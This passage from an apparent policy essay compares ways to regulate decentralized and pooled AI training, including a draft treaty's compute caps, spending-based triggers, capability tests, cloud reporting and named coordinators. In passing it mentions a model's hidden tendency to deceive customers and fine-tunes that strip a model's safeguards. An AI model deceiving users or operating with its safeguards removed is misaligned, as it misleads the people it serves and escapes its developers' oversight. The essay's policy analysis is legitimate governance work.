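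A training run is also harder to stop when no one coordinates it centrally. In a true peer-to-peer network, the contributors' computers coordinate directly with each other, and if one drops out, the rest reorganize and continue. Kryś and colleagues warn that such a network might have no one obvious to hold accountable. By contrast, officials still have some control over an open-weight model, because running it for large numbers of people takes specialized chips, most of which are in big clusters.

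None of this requires training at a single site. Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare — yet* reports researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz's view that only about a dozen companies own enough data centers for a frontier run, even if each combines all its sites. Officials could track those companies' chip purchases. For a domestic law, the number of chip owners therefore matters more than the number of buildings that hold the chips. The article adds that the growth of reinforcement learning could change this.

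Several plans would use control over chips to limit training as well as monitor it. *Keep the Future Human* (2023) proposes an international agency that would set legal limits on computation. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) describes a "Compute Pause Button" that could let only authorized operators run data-center-scale clusters above set thresholds. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) offers a milder plan in which developers could train potentially risky frontier models if they accepted oversight, and their access to the latest chips could depend on taking part.

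### A draft treaty to consolidate the chips

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has long warned that AI could cause human extinction. They have drafted a full treaty to stop anyone from building artificial superintelligence (ASI) until researchers know how to make it safe. They define ASI as AI able to plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. The United States and China would lead the treaty's coalition.

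| Training | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Advance report, approved techniques only, and written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site |
| More than 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| More than 10²³ FLOP of further training on a model that predates the treaty | Banned |

The general ban starts at a tenth of the European compute threshold for systemic risk and a hundredth of the American threshold. At the prices Jack Clark estimated in 2024, a training run of that size would cost at most $1 million. Training DeepSeek-V3 took more than three times as much compute.

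The draft would also require any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, to be in a declared facility open to inspection. Governments would have 120 days to register all such clusters. Scher and colleagues chose a limit high enough to spare hobbyists and low enough to make it hard to train across many small, unregistered sets of chips. With 16 H100s, reaching 10²⁴ operations would take about two years. Rahman (2026) warns in *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* that newer training methods could let developers evade registration by spreading their hardware out, and recommends countermeasures such as chip tracking, forensic accounting and whistleblowing.

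Under this treaty, Covenant-72B's contributors could have trained it from their own separate sites only if those sites were declared facilities. Each contributor's eight B200 chips are about as fast as 18 H100s, which is already over the limit, and the draft counts chips that work together over a network as one cluster. The run used 4.8 × 10²³ operations, so it would also have needed approval.

The contributors could have kept their chips, though. The draft treaty leaves large data centers in private hands, and small owners who had to move their chips could use them remotely, as cloud customers do now. Many owners could therefore still train a model together in one building, the arrangement that Kryś and colleagues marked with a question mark. The treaty centralizes only the location of the chips. A domestic law could rely on purchase records, but rival governments would suspect each other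 of hiding chips, so their inspectors need to see the hardware.

#### Restrictions on research

Article VIII of the draft restricts research on distributed or decentralized training methods "that would enable ASI development outside of monitored facilities". A technical body would class each restricted topic as controlled (officials monitor the work) or prohibited (nobody may fund, teach or publish it). DiLoCo would probably fall into one of these classes, because it can connect strangers' computers as well as Google's data centers.

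Scher and colleagues concede that restricting research is normally a bad idea. They support it here because the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls about threefold a year. At that rate, the 16-chip limit would have to drop below two chips within two years to give the same protection, and home computers would eventually become dangerous too.

#### Could the treaty outlast its reasons?

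The treaty would deliberately ban most decentralized training. The ban would become regulatory lock-in if it continued after the reasons for it had weakened. Scher and colleagues say that centralizing the chips might be unnecessary if inspectors could monitor them remotely through tamper-resistant devices. They expect these devices to need another two to five years of development, and *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an estimate of four further years before enough chips have them.

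The draft requires a review conference every three years, but either the United States or China could block a looser rule, including for reasons unrelated to safety. The research restrictions would also make the review harder, because if officials had kept most people from studying decentralized training, reviewers would have little evidence on whether it could be made safe.

The plan would also give two governments great power over AI. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that officials could abuse the centralized chips and the tracking of researchers, and suggest narrow legal powers, multilateral control and transparency as safeguards. They argue that the current path is worse because a private company would probably build superintelligence, leaving perhaps one to ten people in control of it. That is a serious argument if superintelligence is near, but it is a much weaker reason for moving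 everyone's chips into supervised buildings to reduce the narrower risks that today's state laws address.

### What decentralization could offer

Supporters of decentralized training also worry about concentrated power, but they want to counter it by spreading the ability to build models. Kryś and colleagues describe the hope that cheap, collectively owned models could keep people and countries from depending on a few AI companies.

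Decentralized training may not shift power much. Large companies can adopt any improvement in low-communication training themselves, and they have more chips to use it with. People can also gain some independence by using open-weight models that a company trained centrally, as users of Qwen and DeepSeek already do. Decentralized training would matter most if the companies that train these models stopped publishing the weights.

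A stronger argument is that owners of private data who won't hand it over might let a model train on it where it is. Most models learn mainly from public information, but people and companies hold far more in private, such as conversations, security camera recordings and data from cars. FlexOlmo showed on a small scale that separate data owners can contribute to one model this way. Kryś and colleagues add that this could help countries cooperate, because their data would not have to cross a border.

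Pooling would also let more people take part in research. *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*, an essay by the policy writer Dean Ball in Hyperdimensional, notes that most universities have at best a few hundred GPUs for their whole faculty. Twenty universities with 300 each would have 6,000 together, although researchers would need many of them for other work. Startups and open-source developers could also share chips or borrow spare capacity.

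Kryś and colleagues take no position on whether decentralization is good overall. They suggest judging it by how much it adds to existing risk, and think governments may not need to intervene if decentralized models stay well behind the frontier and defenses are good enough. So far, the largest known decentralized runs have been far smaller than frontier runs. That favors allowing decentralized runs below some threshold and requiring more control above it. Scher and colleagues would object that nobody knows where the danger begins, which is why they set their limits so low.

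### Regulating companies by size

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) describes a useful threshold as a compromise between what officials should scrutinize and what they can measure. Thresholds based on compute or on a company's spending are two examples.

Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, propose regulating large AI developers as companies. Their sample wording covers any "individual or entity" that spent more than $1 billion on general-purpose AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. They offer the figure only as an illustration.

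The main attraction is that officials would no longer have to settle how to count compute. For example, they would not have to decide whether repeated work counts when a training run fails and restarts from a saved copy, or whether all later use counts as training when a model keeps learning after release. A harder question arises when AI automates research. If a regulated model discovers a design that lets a much smaller run produce an equally capable successor, should the law regulate the successor too? Ball and Ramakrishnan think lawmakers could answer such questions, but states might answer them differently, and the answers would soon go out of date.

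A company-wide rule can also cover dangers that don't belong to any one model, such as a stolen algorithm or an employee who sabotages safety systems. Ball and Ramakrishnan compare AI companies to banks, whose failures can make a safe product risky overnight, whereas a drug rarely becomes more dangerous after it leaves the factory. A developer could report at regular intervals on dangerous abilities in anything it was training or running, instead of filing a report for each new model. Nobody would then need to decide whether a fine-tuned or merged version counted as new.

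One objection is that a company could split its spending among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that banking and labor law already have ways to treat related companies as one, and that evasion would be obvious among so few developers. Another objection is that dangerous models may come from much smaller developers. They argue that the largest companies would still need special oversight and that society should invest heavily in defenses, but admit that they have no very good answer for other developers.

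#### What a spending trigger does to a pool

The startup in the earlier example, which pays 82 chip owners $360 million to train an open-weight model with 1.05 × 10²⁶ operations, would be well below the $1 billion trigger, so the rule would add nothing to its costs. A company with its own data centers and a budget above the trigger would have to meet all the requirements. A high spending trigger therefore can't push small developers from pools into centralized training. Ball and Ramakrishnan reasonably expect it to put less pressure on small firms than a compute threshold would.

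But it ties oversight more closely to large companies. Officials would gain experience with those companies, write standards around their procedures and have no authority over anyone else. If a pool later trained a dangerous model, the law would not apply, and the regulator would know little about how such projects work. The compute threshold at least covers the startup.

A bill in Congress combines the two triggers. Jay Obernolte's office announced it on 23 July in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026). According to a summary from Lori Trahan's office (2026), the bill defines a frontier developer using the same threshold as the state laws, 10²⁶ operations. Higher tiers of duties would depend on how much the developer and its affiliates had spent on AI development over the previous 36 months. The bill's text, also from Trahan's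 office (2026), counts spending on fine-tuning, security and evaluation as well as training.

Like any spending test, this one would leave out most of what unpaid volunteers contribute. Representative Scott Franklin, a cosponsor, said the bill focuses only on a "handful of companies" (Ripon Advance, *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI*, 2026).

### Testing what a model can do

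A law could instead apply to any model that shows a dangerous ability in tests, however its developer made it. Whoever controlled the model at that point would carry the duties. Of these designs, this is the closest to a technology-neutral rule such as Part 53 for reactors. According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind already have safety frameworks in which certain abilities trigger stronger security and tighter controls on release.

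*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines frontier AI as general-purpose models and systems that are no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of benchmarks, so the bar rises as the best models improve. The definition would cover a distilled model that matched recent leaders despite its low training compute. It would not cover a model that was good at designing viruses but otherwise outdated, so a law using this definition would also need tests for specific dangers.

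Scher and colleagues would rather limit abilities than compute. The main difficulty is timing, because nobody can confidently predict a model's abilities before training it. Ball and Ramakrishnan add that developers have a reason not to look for dangerous abilities if finding one brings new duties.

Using the tests as a second stage would reduce both problems. Developers above a compute or spending threshold would have to test their models, and the results would determine any further duties. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that a law might reasonably cover any developer whose model clearly shows highly dangerous abilities, but they urge caution while experts disagree on how to recognize such abilities.

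Most people who fine-tune or merge models would never reach the first stage, and requiring them all to test would revive the problems with broad duties on modifiers. A public institute could test the most downloaded versions itself, which would miss obscure models but put no burden on hobbyists.

### Duties on whoever offers the model

Deployment duties begin when someone offers a model to others or uses it for sensitive work. A company that hosted a volunteer-trained model would have to check it and watch for misuse, as it would with a model from a large laboratory. China's filing system already works roughly this way. *Beyond Training* describes support for monitoring models after release, even among researchers sympathetic to compute thresholds. MAIAM would go further by using capability tests to decide which users may obtain a given ability.

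Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that such rules can apply very broadly. They cite HB 1709, a Texas bill under serious consideration until March 2025, which would have required risk plans and impact assessments for AI systems that could materially affect people's access to jobs, loans and other services. Read literally, the bill might have covered a company that advertised a job on social media, because an algorithm decides who sees the ad.

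Lawmakers could avoid this by applying the rules only to companies that run highly capable models for large numbers of people. Such companies need big clusters, so officials could find most of them. But the gap in China's system would remain, because these duties don't cover dangers that arise before release. Customers are also unlikely to detect a model's hidden tendency to deceive them. Deployment duties therefore work best alongside duties on developers.

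### Duties on computing providers

Rules could also require cloud companies that rent out chips to verify a customer's identity, keep records and report very large training runs once the customer has used a set amount of computing. The companies already collect much of this information for billing. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes a proposal in which the cloud company would add up each customer's chip-hours and set warnings at fractions of a legal threshold.

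Software can help distinguish AI training from other work. In one set of experiments, it did so with 95 percent accuracy, using signs such as power consumption and network traffic. Researchers have not systematically tested it against customers who try to disguise their work, and it becomes less accurate when training is spread across several cloud companies.

Dividing the work is also the main way to avoid the legal duty. Ball's essay argues that if the threshold for customer checks were published, people would know how much they could rent in one place without attracting attention. Transformer reports the reply that cloud companies could share information through a government program. This is realistic as long as only a few companies can supply enough chips for a frontier run.

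Identity checks on rented computing do not cover chips that developers own. The largest companies train in their own data centers, and volunteers may use their own machines, so the checks would apply mainly to startups and other renters. This is acceptable because an identity check is a small burden, but heavier duties on rented computing would favor companies rich enough to buy their own chips.

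### A named coordinator for joint runs

When several independent owners train a model together, the law could require them to name a person or organization to be in charge before the run passes a compute threshold. This coordinator would have a developer's duties and would need real power to pause training, delay release and keep records. European guidelines already come close to this for consortia. In the American state laws, such a requirement would remove much of the doubt about whether strangers who lend GPUs are "acting in concert".

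Today's projects could probably comply. Kryś and colleagues explain that most networks of GPUs have some central control, either because updates pass through one server or because an organization assigns the work and monitors the computers. Covenant AI, for example, could have served as coordinator.

The rule would ban a fully peer-to-peer run above the threshold because the run would have nobody to name. This departs from strict neutrality with good reason, because someone has to be able to stop a dangerous run. Developers could still choose how many sites and owners to involve.

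Some pools might appoint a coordinator who has no real power over the run. Officials could test this by asking the coordinator to pause the run for an hour while the model was still small. Even a coordinator with real power could not stop contributors who had saved the whole model from continuing to train it, so the rule would also have to oblige contributors to stop on request or require the model to be split so that none of them held all of it.

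### Scheduled review of thresholds

Any numerical trigger can go out of date, so a review clause sets a date by which a regulator or legislature must reconsider it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites a recommendation to raise the European threshold to 10²⁶ FLOP and review it periodically. The Commission can already change the threshold, and the recommendation would add a schedule for reviewing it. *Frontier AI Auditing* also recommends that any threshold for audits be changeable, and Restrepo (2026), in *The FRONTIER Act Explained*, reports that officials could adjust that bill's thresholds by rule.

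Reviewers would first have to agree on whether to raise or lower the compute threshold. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* expects its threshold to rise, so that it keeps covering only a few frontier systems. *Keep the Future Human* would let its agency lower the limit, because better algorithms make the same compute more dangerous. A single threshold can't serve both purposes, because raising it to spare small developers also exempts models as capable as those that worried officials a few years earlier.

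Ball and Ramakrishnan doubt that training compute would remain a good measure of risk even with frequent updates by experts, and they note that few officials have the technical knowledge to make them. They expect a trigger based on spending to need fewer updates, since the leading companies change more slowly than their models. Published criteria would help developers planning a long training run anticipate the next change. Scher and colleagues add an emergency procedure in which a change takes effect immediately but lapses after 30 days unless approved.

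Changing the number does not settle who is responsible for a pool or a chain of modifiers. A useful review would therefore also check whether any projects had struggled to fit the law's definitions.

### Four difficult models

The table applies each design to four models, all of which could be dangerous:

- **Volunteer-trained model:** unpaid volunteers train it on their own chips with 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations.
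- **Fine-tune:** one person removes an open-weight model's safeguards in an afternoon.
- **Merge:** a hobbyist averages two open-weight models on a home computer.
- **Distilled model:** a startup rents chips and uses 4.9 × 10²⁴ operations to train a student, partly on a closed model's answers.

Only capability tests and deployment duties could cover all four, and both depend on someone noticing the model.

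| Design | Volunteer-trained model | Fine-tune | Merge | Distilled model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training caps and registered clusters | Banned | Allowed, because it uses so little compute | Allowed, for the same reason | Banned, at nearly five times the cap |
| Entity-based rules with a $1 billion trigger | Probably not covered, because little money changes hands | Not covered | Not covered | Startup not covered, though the teacher's developer probably is |
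| Capability tests | Covered if someone tests it | Covered if someone tests it, but the modifier may not know how | Covered if someone tests it, at far more cost than the merge | Covered if someone tests it, despite its low compute |
| Deployment duties | Covered when a company hosts it | Covered when hosted, but not in private use | Covered when hosted, but not in private use | Covered when the startup sells access |
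| Duties on computing providers | Missed, because the volunteers own the chips | Too small to notice | Missed, because it needs no rented chips | Visible if the reporting limit is low enough |
| Named coordinator | Covered if the coordinator has real control | Does not apply | Does not apply | Does not apply |
| Scheduled review of a compute threshold | Already above the threshold, but responsibility stays unclear | No practical threshold would cover it | No practical threshold would cover it | Covered only if officials set the threshold below its total |
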